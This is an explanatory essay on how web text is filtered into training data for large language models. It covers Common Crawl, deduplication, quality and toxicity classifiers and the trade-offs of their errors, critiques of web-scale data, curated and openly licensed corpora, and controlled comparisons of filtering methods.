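# Whether filtering can repair the training data of large language models

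## How web text is turned into training data

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text that people have put on the web. A good deal of that text is spam, boilerplate or abuse, and the collection as a whole reflects the prejudices and gaps of the people who wrote it. Developers deal with this mainly by running automatic filters before training and deleting whatever the filters flag. Critics doubt that deletion can repair a collection that nobody chose carefully. Others think good filters are enough, or would rather correct the model later, or would rewrite and label the bad text instead of deleting it. Much of the disagreement depends on what the filters actually do.

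Training has two main stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model gets a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right token a little more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but doesn't consistently answer questions or refuse requests. Post-training trains it to do so, using example dialogues, people's ratings of answers, and tasks that a program can check. Some developers now add a stage between the two. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens, then "midtraining", then four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Filters for web text matter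 most in pretraining, where most of the web text is used.

### Common Crawl

Most open pretraining data starts with Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, after leaving Google, to give outsiders the kind of web archive that only search companies had. Its crawler fetches pages every month, and anyone can download the results. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. Almost everyone else who discloses their sources uses Common Crawl, according to Baack's study for the Mozilla Foundation, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. The study draws on interviews with the nonprofit's director and main crawl engineer in mid-2023.

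Common Crawl cannot fetch every page, so it has to prioritize. Since 2017 it has ranked web domains by harmonic centrality, which measures how close a domain is to all the others in the network of links. Every other domain adds 1/*d* to the score, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path from it. A direct link adds 1, a path of two links adds a half, and a domain with no path adds nothing. Google's PageRank, by contrast, gives more weight to links from important pages. The crawler is more likely to visit a domain with a high score, and it takes more pages from it. It also raises the priority of addresses that are new or that it has not seen for a while.

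Each crawl samples sites and then pages within each site, so it includes some Wikipedia articles and misses others. At the time of the interviews, the monthly quota was about three billion pages, drawn from 25 billion known addresses. About half of each month's addresses had appeared in earlier crawls. Most of the text is English, partly because the servers are in the United States and multilingual sites tend to show them the English version. Facebook has long blocked the crawler, and a growing number of publishers, including the New York Times, now do too. The crawl engineer told Baack that the common claim that the archive holds the entire web is "absolutely not true".

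Apart from fighting spam, Common Crawl does not judge what it collects. Its director reasoned that a researcher who wants to measure hate speech in a country needs data that includes it. This policy is sensible for an archive, but it means that anyone who trains a model on the archive must decide what to leave out.

### From web page to training text

Nearly every pipeline uses the same few steps, though not always in the same order. The first is text extraction. Common Crawl supplies each page as both raw HTML and plain text, but the plain text is full of menus and advertisements. Two of the best-documented open pipelines therefore start from the HTML and use software that tries to isolate the main text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes one, built at the company Hugging Face. *DataComp-LM*, or DCLM (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), describes the other,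 built as a shared test bed for data filtering. Both teams got better models from this change alone.

Next, a small classifier estimates the probability that each page is in a given language. FineWeb keeps a page if its score for English is at least 0.65. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that discards about half of all documents before applying any quality rules, most of them because they are not in English.

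The next step applies rules of thumb about length, punctuation and repetition. The historical template is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from a single month's crawl for *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They kept only pages with at least a 99% probability of being in English, and only lines that had at least three words and ended in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They dropped any page with fewer than five sentences or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". They also dropped any page with a curly bracket, since curly brackets are common in program code and rare in prose. Finally, they dropped any page that contained even one word from a public list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words, which removed a good deal besides pornography.

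Each of these rules works only if some surface feature goes along with bad text, and few of the early rules were tested much. Penedo and colleagues later tried the C4 rules one at a time and dropped the punctuation rule because it alone deletes around 30% of all tokens. To find gentler replacements, they computed more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse batch of web text, looked for values that separated the two, and trained small models to test 16 candidate rules. They kept three. One deletes a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, which removes about 10% of tokens. The other two target pages with many repeated lines and pages made up mostly of very short lines.

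Developers also apply blocklists to web addresses, usually at the start of the pipeline because this takes little computation. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues combined a list of 4.6 million blocked domains with a score for suspicious words in the address. They found that commonly used lists wrongly included popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites, and warned that word rules like C4's can easily block medical and legal pages.

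Deduplication removes copies, which are very common on the web. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, most pipelines use a method called MinHash. FineWeb's version cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them. The probability that two documents match on any given fingerprint equals their overlap *s*, which is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number that appear in either. The fingerprints are in 14 groups of eight, and two documents count as duplicates if they match on all eight in at least one group. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% at an overlap of 0.75 but only about 5% at 0.5, so the method mostly leaves loosely similar pages alone.

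Removing more duplicates can make the training data worse. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawls at once, starting with the newest, a crawl from 2013 shrank to a tenth of its size. Models trained on the text that was kept from that crawl did worse than models trained on the text that was removed. The kept text had more advertisements and more incoherent lists of keywords. Presumably the pages worth keeping online appeared again in later crawls and were removed as duplicates, while the junk was unique and stayed in. The team went back to removing duplicates within each crawl separately.

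By this point most of the crawl is gone. RefinedWeb's pipeline keeps 48% of documents after the address and language checks, 23% after the rules, and little more than a tenth after deduplication. For the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the rules of thumb alone removed 76% of the pool. Most of the deleted pages are in the wrong language, badly formed or repeated, and very few are deleted for toxicity.

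### Scoring what remains

Rules cannot separate a dull but grammatical sales page from a good encyclopedia article, so developers also score every document with a classifier and discard those below a threshold. *CCNet* (2019) described an early version, which used a small language model trained on Wikipedia and measured how badly it predicted each page. The program then sorted the pages in each language into thirds, from those the model predicted best, which resembled Wikipedia, to those it predicted worst.

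*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes a related method, which OpenAI used for GPT-3. Its researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish reference texts from raw Common Crawl. The reference texts were Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. To keep mostly high-scoring documents but also some that were unlike the reference texts, the program drew a random number for each document and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 minus its score. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution, which yields many small values and a few large ones. With OpenAI's setting, the chance of being kept is (2 − score)⁻⁹. A document with a perfect score is always kept, one with 0.9 is kept 42% of the time, one with 0.5 less than 3% of the time, and one with zero about once in 500. Filtering and deduplication together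 cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or some 400 billion tokens, compared with 3 billion for English Wikipedia.

DCLM's classifier is nearly as simple, looking only at words and pairs of words, but it learned from different examples of good text. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were a random sample of lightly filtered web pages. The other half, the good examples, came from a set of written instructions with answers and from high-scoring posts in a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations suited to a five-year-old. The pipeline starts with a pool of 240 trillion tokens, applies rules and deduplication, and then keeps the 10% of remaining documents that score highest.

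It has since become common to have a language model grade the pages. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 give 460,000 web pages up to five points each for educational value. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, a third if it introduces ideas relevant to a school curriculum, and a fifth if it is outstanding for teaching children. The team aimed the instructions at school level so that abstracts of technical papers would not score highest. Grading all 15 trillion tokens with a large model would have taken far too much computing time, so they trained a small classifier to imitate its grades and ran that over everything, which took 6,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips. They kept pages with three points or more, leaving 1.3 trillion tokens.

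Current pipelines combine several such scores. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on open models, scores 7.75 billion web documents with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two others, converts each score to one of 20 grades, and assigns each document the best of its three grades. A page can therefore reach the top grade even if only one classifier rates it highly. The top grade holds 947 million documents, about 12% of the total.

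The RefinedWeb team, by contrast, refused to use machine-learned filters for anything except identifying language, for fear of adding biases. "Quality" also has a narrow meaning in this literature. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it most plainly, as a classifier's predicted usefulness for pretraining and "not intrinsic document quality". A candid personal essay can score badly on every scale above even if nothing is wrong with it.

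Toxicity classifiers are built the same way but trained on different examples. The best known is Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It was trained on online comments that people had rated, and it returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text rude, disrespectful or otherwise off-putting. Developers also build their own classifiers. For a family of Portuguese models, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used a language model to rate 700,000 documents for toxicity and educational quality, then trained small classifiers on the ratings. In the pipeline of *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a dedicated classifier screens for prohibited content, and safety is also one of eight measures, along with others such as grammar and information density, in the score used to decide which documents to keep. When a score combines so many measures, it is hard to tell afterwards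 why a particular page was removed.

### Faults of documents and patterns across a collection

These filters are meant to remove three kinds of fault. Two of them, low quality and toxicity, can be judged one document at a time. A reader can tell what is wrong with a page of keyword spam or a racist rant without seeing any other page. People will disagree about borderline cases, such as a court report that quotes a threat or a novel with a bigoted narrator, but the disagreement is still about that one document.

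Bias often lies in the proportions of a collection rather than in any single document. Penedo and colleagues counted words in a sample of about 10 billion tokens from FineWeb. "Man" appeared much more often than "woman", and "christian" more often than any other religious term they tried. "Jewish" appeared disproportionately with "dating" and "singles", and "woman" with "dating" and "family". The researchers judged the skews mild on the whole. An advertisement for a Jewish dating site contains nothing offensive or false, but a model that learns to predict FineWeb's text also learns the collection's proportions.

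A filter evaluates one document at a time, so it cannot detect an imbalance across a collection. Suppose a collection has 1,000 biographies of engineers, 900 of them about men. A classifier gives each biography the same score it would have given if the other 999 had all been about women. Evening out the numbers by deletion alone would require removing 800 accurate, inoffensive biographies. Adding text, or showing the model some texts more often than others, would be a more natural remedy, but neither is filtering.

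Deleting text can still change patterns in the data by accident. After the educational filter removed more than 90% of FineWeb's tokens, the link between "woman" and dating weakened. "Woman" became associated with "pregnancy", "mother" and "children", while "man" leaned slightly towards "war" and "king". People may disagree about whether this is an improvement, but it was a by-product of favouring pages about history and health. Filtering can also do harm by introducing a new skew if its mistakes affect one group's writing more than others'. A toxicity filter can catch openly hateful text, which is both toxic and biased, but it can't catch subtler bias.

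### What a filter's errors add up to

Even for faults that do sit in single documents, filters make mistakes in two directions. Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 documents and 2% of them, 20,000, are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It deletes 18,000 harmful documents and 49,000 harmless ones. That leaves 2,000 harmful documents among 933,000, so their share falls from 2% to about 0.21%. In general, if *p* is the harmful share at the start, *c* the rate at which the filter catches harmful documents and *f* the rate at which it flags harmless ones, the share left over is

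*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Both sides of the argument can use this example. The filter removes nine tenths of the harmful text, but almost three quarters of the documents it deletes are harmless. This happens even though it is right about 95% of harmless pages, because harmless pages outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. The harmless share of deletions grows as harmful documents become rarer. If 0.2% of documents were harmful instead of 2%, the same filter would delete 1,800 harmful documents and 49,900 harmless ones. The small percentage of harmful text that remains can also be a large amount. In a collection of FineWeb's size, 0.21% would be about 32 billion tokens, ten times the English Wikipedia text that went into GPT-3.

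A classifier scores each document, and the developer chooses the cutoff at which a document counts as harmful. Lowering the cutoff flags more harmful documents but also more harmless ones. The first and last rows below use invented but plausible rates for the same filter at other cutoffs.

| Setting | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Harmful deleted | Harmless deleted | Harmful left | Share left |
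|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 1% | 14,000 | 9,800 | 6,000 | 0.61% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 2,000 | 0.21% |
| Strict | 97% | 15% | 19,400 | 147,000 | 600 | 0.07% |

Moving the threshold from lenient to middle removes 4,000 more harmful documents, along with about ten harmless ones for each. Moving it from middle to strict removes another 1,400 harmful documents, along with 70 harmless ones for each. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

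Developers seldom set thresholds by counting errors like this, partly because nobody knows the true labels of billions of pages. OpenAI tuned its random cut-off to match the scores of WebText. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open dataset filtered with OpenAI's method, reports that the share of text kept fell from 59% at the loosest setting tested to 6% at the tightest. Its developers chose a setting that kept 24% because it gave them the amount of text they needed. Li and colleagues compared keeping the top 10, 15 and 20% of documents and chose the top 10% because the resulting models did best on most of their test scores. The FineWeb-Edu team chose its cut-off in a similar way. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), lowering that cut-off from three points to two increases the text kept from 1.3 trillion tokens to 5.4 trillion.

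Developers sometimes check the pages their filters discard. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model whose developers planned to keep only pages graded three or higher, on a scale they had calibrated to give gambling sites and advertising low grades. When they read the pages graded two, they found that the large majority were genuine news, recipes, stock-market reports and articles. The low grades were partly due to suspect words such as "bet" being matched inside harmless ones such as "betondan", Turkish for "from concrete". The developers lowered the cut-off to two.

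## The case for choosing sources instead of filtering the web

The Turkish developers could correct their cut-off because they had read the pages it would delete. OpenAI reported no such check for GPT-3's filter. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that the filter was reportedly good at removing unintelligible text, but pointed out that nobody had measured what else it removed.

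In the fourth section of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues argue against relying on filters to repair training data. They object to what filters delete, but they also argue that a collection scraped from the web is missing many voices before any filter runs, and that no rule for deleting pages can add them.

### Who is missing before the filter runs

People who write online are younger than average and more often live in rich countries, and the sites that developers favour draw on an even narrower group. WebText, for instance, consists of pages linked from Reddit. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, women and girls made up between 8.8% and 15%.

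Some people get online and are then driven off. The paper cites ethnographic research that recorded several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that had sent the threats. The people who remain keep adding text and shaping the platform to suit themselves. This makes it less welcoming to everyone else, so the imbalance grows.

Others write on sites that a crawler is less likely to find. Bender and colleagues give the example of older people who blog in the US and UK, some of whom prefer blogs to social media for discussing age discrimination. They offered no measurements, but few sites link to such blogs, and Common Crawl's link-based ranking, which Baack later described, would make it less likely to collect them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl also misses everything behind a login, including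 much of social media.

The filter runs only after that. C4's blocklist has about 400 entries, mostly about sex, with a handful of racial slurs and white-supremacist terms. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the list may well remove pornography and some hate speech. But it also contains "twink", a slang word for a slim young gay man, so it deletes pages that gay people wrote for each other. When a group has reclaimed a slur, a blocklist deletes the friendly uses along with the hostile ones, and the model trains on fewer texts that describe the group in a good light. Other researchers have since measured what this list removes.

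These losses multiply. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, and at each of the four steps its writing is 80% as likely as everyone else's to get through. Its share of the finished collection is then 9.3%. If the developer replaces the last step with a filter that passes both groups' writing at the same rate, the share rises only to 11.3%. The developer could restore it to 20% by deleting almost half of everyone else's writing from the collection, but only if it knew who had written what. Deletion still would not add writing by people who had left Twitter or whose blogs the crawler had missed.

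The numbers in that example are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. Bender and colleagues have good support for their claim that some people's writing is missing from the training data. They also claim that white-supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than in the general population, but they give no count of such views in either. The Reddit survey is indirect evidence at best, because it describes the people who posted the links, while WebText consists of the linked pages, many of which other people wrote.

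### Problems that a better filter would leave

Bender and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a better filter would fix most of the problems in the training data. One is that toxicity classifiers have biases of their own. Perspective API has given higher toxicity scores to sentences that mention marginalized groups or even contain particular people's names. Bender and colleagues raise this as a problem for testing finished models, but it matters just as much for filtering, because developers use the same kind of classifier for both. If a filter wrongly deletes harmless text about a group, a test with a similar classifier may not reveal the mistake.

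Testing also finds only the biases that someone thinks to look for. Most of the audits that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reviews start from categories that US law protects, such as race and gender. An auditor who works from that list would probably miss a prejudice about caste. Bias also often involves no offensive words. The paper gives the example of a writer who calls a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", which treats the woman as childish and the sexism as normal.

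A fixed dataset also goes out of date as norms change. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and wrote and revised articles about earlier cases. A model trained on an older copy of Wikipedia would have learned the older framing. Bender and colleagues call this "value-lock". They thought that even large companies could not afford to retrain their biggest models often enough to keep up, and that updating a model with a smaller batch of new text would again require someone to choose the text carefully. The cost argument applies less to a developer who trains a new model on fresh crawls every year, though a fresh crawl still contains plenty of old pages.

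Finally, someone has to define what counts as harmful, whether text is filtered automatically or a committee picks sources by hand. Men and women, for instance, differ significantly in what they consider sexual harassment online, so any definition will match some people's views and not others'. Bender and colleagues ask developers to make such choices deliberately and write them down.

### Documentation debt

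"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for when a developer's dataset is undocumented and has grown too large to document afterwards. The idea comes from software, where programmers who skip the documentation leave the job to whoever maintains the code later. With training data, the later job may be impossible. If a model is then found to be biased, nobody can trace the bias to its source in the data, and people harmed by the model cannot hold anyone to account.

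"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that developers set aside money for documentation at the start of a project and collect only as much text as they can document with it. The budget then determines the size of the dataset, whereas most developers begin with a target size. The paper also recommends seeking out communities that write little online. It cites the movement to decolonize education, which has turned to oral histories because colonial views dominate the written record.

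The advice to document training data includes no estimate of how large a documented dataset could be, and the answer depends on what counts as documentation. At one minute per document, one person working full-time would need about 67 years to read the eight million documents in WebText and nearly 65,000 years to read the 7.75 billion web documents in the K2-Horizon pipeline. Documenting a modern dataset page by page is therefore impractical. The projects that have tried to follow the advice mostly document sources, and a few hundred sources are manageable. But even a good description of an archive of court decisions doesn't identify the pages that contain a judge's racist remarks.

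### Archives and image collections

Bender and colleagues took the comparison with archives from *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019). Archivists have collected human records for far longer than computer scientists have, and they begin by deciding what they want. Jo and Gebru place collections on a scale from "laissez-faire", such as a general web crawl, to "interventionist", such as the Hoover Archives at Stanford. At Hoover, a committee sets the mission and a more specific collecting policy. Curators then judge whether each batch of material is authentic, rare and worth keeping for future generations. Other staff go through it by folder or document and may discard items that are irrelevant or too private. Archivists therefore delete material too, but only after selecting it for a purpose, and they keep records of these decisions.

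Jo and Gebru applied this to WebText, where the only interventions they could find were a minimum of three upvotes per link and a blocklist of offensive forums. They drafted a mission statement for a companion dataset of American English from people who seldom write online. It would cover older people, rural areas, immigrant neighbourhoods and places with poor internet access. They suggested filling it by searching existing community archives, recording oral histories and sending out staff or collection kits.

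Choosing sources has drawbacks. Full-time staff and careful records are expensive at the scale of machine learning, companies have commercial reasons to keep data to themselves, and selective collecting gives curators power over what the collection contains. A respectable source can also be skewed. The Wall Street Journal has editors and standards, but its text is mostly about business and tends to favour free trade.

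The other forerunner is Prabhu and Birhane's *Large image datasets* (2020), which examined collections of pictures that researchers had gathered from the web to train image-recognition systems. It listed several collections with millions of pictures each, including one with over 300 million, and gave the number of consensual images in each as zero. Bender and colleagues quote Prabhu and Birhane's remark, which draws on the scholar Ruha Benjamin, that it is "a fantasy" to feed AI systems on the world's "beauty, ugliness, and cruelty" and expect them to reflect only the beauty.

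Prabhu and Birhane also recommended quite a lot of cleaning up afterwards. The curators of ImageNet, the best-known of these datasets, had judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive and planned to remove them. Prabhu and Birhane supported this and wanted similar removals elsewhere. They also wanted the workers who check images to have explicit instructions for filtering out unethical ones during collection. But they objected to treating any quick fix as a full solution.

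### Rogers and Baack on curation and filtering

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* started a heated argument, which Rogers (2021) tried to sort out in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*. Rogers counts any choice about what to include in a dataset as curation. By that definition, developers are curating whether they apply C4's blocklist or use a whole crawl, so they can only decide how much thought to give it.

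Rogers supports this with the point from linguistics that there is no "language in general". A collection of British English gathered only in London would misrepresent the rest of the country, and a web crawl likewise represents an unknown mixture of people. The mixture matters because people pick up language from what they read, and by 2021 GPT-3 was already producing 4.5 billion words a day.

Rogers spends much of the paper answering objections to curation. An anonymous reviewer had argued that modern datasets are so large that they are no longer samples but "the entire data universe". Rogers answered that most human speech never reaches the open web, and much of what people write is inside closed platforms such as Facebook. The datasets are therefore still samples, and collecting more data from a skewed source does not remove the skew.

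A harder objection is that nobody can say which values and whose speech a curated dataset should represent. Rogers agrees that no single answer is correct, and says the danger is in imposing one on everyone without telling them. If developers documented their choices, users could see whose language a model had learned, and communities could press for changes. This is reasonable, but it depends on users having alternatives.

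Others, including Goldberg in a reply to Bender and colleagues, had suggested that developers could keep the bad text and deal with it by technical means. Rogers treats this as an open question for experiments and thinks it could work together with curation. Either way, someone would have to define the unwanted behaviour, build a test for it and check that the test did not overlap with the training data, which is much of the work that curation requires. The claim that curation is inevitable establishes that no choice of data is neutral, but it doesn't show whether people choosing sources get better results than a classifier choosing pages.

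Baack is the most favourable to filtering. He recommends that developers filter more and find better methods, since the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl mainly target pornography or favour pages that resemble what Reddit users upvote. He writes that the difficulty of deciding what is harmful "does not justify minimal effort". He also proposes independent bodies dedicated to filtering Common Crawl publicly and continuously. At present, model developers make most filtered versions as a step towards other goals, and do not update them when critics find faults. Baack suggests that Common Crawl could publicize its biases, let outsiders request changes to the crawl, and require anyone who trains on its data to disclose how they filtered it. Even so, he concludes that relying less on Common Crawl and more on curated datasets could reduce bias and harm.

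None of these writers wants developers to train general-purpose models on a raw crawl. Bender and colleagues come closest to rejecting filters, because they want developers to select data deliberately instead of scraping everything and weeding it "haphazardly" afterwards. Jo and Gebru, like Prabhu and Birhane, accept deletion as one part of careful collecting. Rogers takes no side between methods as long as developers document them, and Baack objects only to careless filtering.

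### Can selection supply enough text?

The obvious objection to hand-picked sources is that they are too small. Bender and colleagues partly answered this by asking whether ever larger models were necessary at all, and urged researchers to look for methods that were not "endlessly data hungry". This doesn't help a developer who wants a competitive general-purpose model, since recent ones have trained on more than 20 trillion tokens. According to Baack, most developers since 2020 have combined chosen sources with web crawls because they consider the chosen sources too small and too uniform on their own.

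The first large attempt to do better was BigScience, a year-long collaboration that began in May 2021 with over a thousand participants. Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, worked on its dataset, as did Rogers. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset, which contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience used it to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. *BLOOM* (2022) explains that the team wanted to narrow the gap between the people who develop such technology and those who use it, willingly or not.

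Volunteers chose and documented the sources for 62% of ROOTS. They held events with regional groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and catalogued 252 sources. Participants also proposed websites, and together with the catalogue these gave 614 web domains. The team looked for the domains in 18 Common Crawl archives instead of crawling them itself. The archives had no data for 48 of them. After the team cleaned the rest and removed very small collections, 147 usable datasets remained. A project that selects sites this way can ignore Common Crawl's ranking, but it is still limited to pages that Common Crawl fetched.

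The other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made extract of Common Crawl. Laurençon and colleagues included it because earlier models had relied so heavily on Common Crawl that leaving it out would have made comparisons unfair, and because without it they were about a third short of the text they needed for their computing budget. So the scale objection applied even to a project that had set out to choose its sources.

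OSCAR was still filtered, though more carefully than usual. Native speakers set the thresholds for each language and saw the effect of each setting on real pages. The filters removed 5% of documents in Basque, 17% in English and 49% in Bengali. For the blocklists, speakers picked words typical of pornographic spam and avoided general words about sexuality, preferring to let some spam through rather than delete harmless pages. This addresses the complaint about "twink" fairly directly. Careful filtering did much less for languages that are scarce on the web. The African language group came to 0.4 gigabytes, against 1,322 for the languages of Europe and Asia.

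### Openly licensed collections

More recent projects mostly select sources by copyright status. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) present eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, says in its announcement, also titled *The Common Pile v0.1*, that the work took two years. The group's earlier dataset, the Pile, had drawn copyright takedown notices.

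Checking licences took a lot of manual work. The team searched 52 Common Crawl archives for pages with a Creative Commons notice, but a notice may apply only to a single photograph on the page. So they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where the licence covered all the content. They also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels and transcribed 1.1 million videos.

Even this collection needed filters before anyone could train on it. Kandpal and colleagues removed duplicates, badly scanned pages and text that was not in English, and they filtered the web pages using DCLM's quality classifier with a very low threshold. They also applied two toxicity classifiers that, like Perspective API, were trained on rated online comments. The critics' worries about such classifiers therefore apply here too, even though people chose what went into the collection.

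Researchers compared the datasets by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on three other openly licensed collections on every test. The model trained on FineWeb was best on most tests, but the Common Pile model was best on two that draw on scientific and scholarly knowledge. The Common Pile model was clearly worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because the collection has few personal blogs and little about hobbies or sport.

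The team then trained Comma, a model with seven billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half the tests, and was especially good at code. Those models date from 2023. The team also compared Comma with the newer Qwen3, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, which did better on most tests. To reach even one trillion tokens, the team had planned to repeat some sources up to six times. For a second version, trained on two trillion tokens, they repeated some sources up to 16 times. It performed about as well as Llama 2, but repetition on that scale probably brings diminishing returns.

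Models trained on chosen text can match models trained on the same amount of ordinary web text, at least on tests of knowledge and code, but there isn't enough chosen text for the largest training runs. A smaller model may not need as much. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on 169.5 billion tokens, all from the Common Pile. It was the best open model of its size on the paper's set of language tests.

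These tests do not measure bias, and selecting text by open licence is an odd way to pursue what Bender and colleagues wanted. US patents are the Common Pile's second-largest source, and the collection also includes centuries of court decisions and many books from before 1929. Such text is easy to document, but much of it was written by officials and professionals, and the older material reflects the attitudes of its time. An open licence also does not settle whether people consented to having their work used for training. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose one did not necessarily have language models in mind. Prabhu and Birhane had already criticized image researchers for treating Creative Commons licences as consent.

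Several projects have since taken the same approach for particular languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German text from 41 sources, again with quality filtering and deduplication. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) adds 36 billion tokens of new Dutch text. Its developers also train on a private dataset that includes text licensed specifically to them, which is another way to overcome the limits of open text.

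Selecting sources by hand also produces mistakes that need cleaning up. For *MixtureVitae* (2025), two team members, one with legal training, checked the terms of about 50 web domains and then extracted matching pages from existing web datasets. The extraction also picked up spam sites with similar names, which the team had to remove by hand and add to blocklists.

A developer can also document its training data while still relying on filtered web pages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, whose developers published every source in its training mixture, with the number of tokens and how often the model saw them. Outsiders could rebuild about 99% of the mixture. But it includes Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's filtered version of Common Crawl, and most of the pages in that dataset remain unread even though the dataset is listed.

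## The case that good filters work

Developers can test whether filtering a dataset like Nemotron-CC helped, even though nobody has read most of its pages, by training two models that differ only in their data and comparing the results. Defenders of filtering rely on such experiments. They argue that the failures critics describe came from crude tools, such as C4's list of bad words, and that a classifier trained on better examples works. They argue this both for filters that select useful text and for filters that remove a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, so that the model never learns it.

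### Controlled tests of quality filters

For years it was hard to tell which filter was best, because research groups compared models that differed in size, design and length of training as well as in data. Li and colleagues built DCLM to hold everything except the data constant. Anyone who proposes a dataset trains a prescribed model on it, with prescribed code, and runs 53 tests. In the smallest experiment, a model with 412 million parameters is trained on 8.2 billion tokens, and in the largest, a model with 6.9 billion parameters is trained on 276 billion tokens. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments. Datasets ranked roughly the same across model sizes, so a developer can test filters on small models.

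Their main score, Core, averages results on 22 of the tests, on a scale where random guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100. They also report results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns about 25%.

RefinedWeb, a dataset made entirely of filtered Common Crawl pages, beat two datasets that included hand-picked text. Li and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens from each of four older datasets. The model trained on RefinedWeb scored 36.9 on Core, compared with 35.3 for RedPajama and 35.0 for Dolma, which both add chosen sources such as Wikipedia to filtered web pages. The model trained on C4 scored 34.2. Filtering may not explain all of RefinedWeb's lead, because its pipeline extracts text from HTML, while the other three used Common Crawl's plain text. In a smaller experiment, better extraction alone added at least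 2.5 points.

RefinedWeb has no quality classifier. Adding one can help a good deal or hardly at all, depending on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained the same simple type of classifier on each of four sets of good examples, kept the 10% of pages that each one scored highest, and again trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens.

| Examples of good text | Core | MMLU |
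|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and simple explanations from Reddit | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| An approximation of GPT-3's mix: Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Reddit-linked pages alone | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Filtering with a classifier trained on OpenAI's choice of examples produced a model barely better than the one trained on RefinedWeb, and using Wikipedia or Reddit-linked pages alone as examples produced worse ones. The comparison is rough because the classifiers filtered Li and colleagues' reproduction of RefinedWeb. Still, it is good evidence that the early quality filters were poor and that much better ones were possible.

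Li and colleagues found that people's judgments of quality were of limited value in identifying useful training data, so a developer has to test a filter by training models on its output, not just by reading it. In a comparison of 1.4-billion-parameter models, the one trained on pages chosen by the simple classifier scored 30.2 on Core, against 27.5 with no quality filter. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful led to a score of 28.6. Keeping the fifth of pages with the highest PageRank lowered the score to 26.1, which suggests that a page's popularity among other websites is a poor guide to whether it helps a model.

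Li and colleagues also tested whether hand-picked sources improve filtered web text. They replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, program code and answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. This raised the score for C4 from 23.7 to 25.9 and for RefinedWeb from 25.1 to 26.5, but lowered it for DCLM's own filtered data from 31.1 to 29.9. The added sources therefore helped only when the filter was weak, at least on tests that mostly measure language understanding. DCLM's data was weaker on code and mathematics, and the team added specialized collections of both for their largest model.

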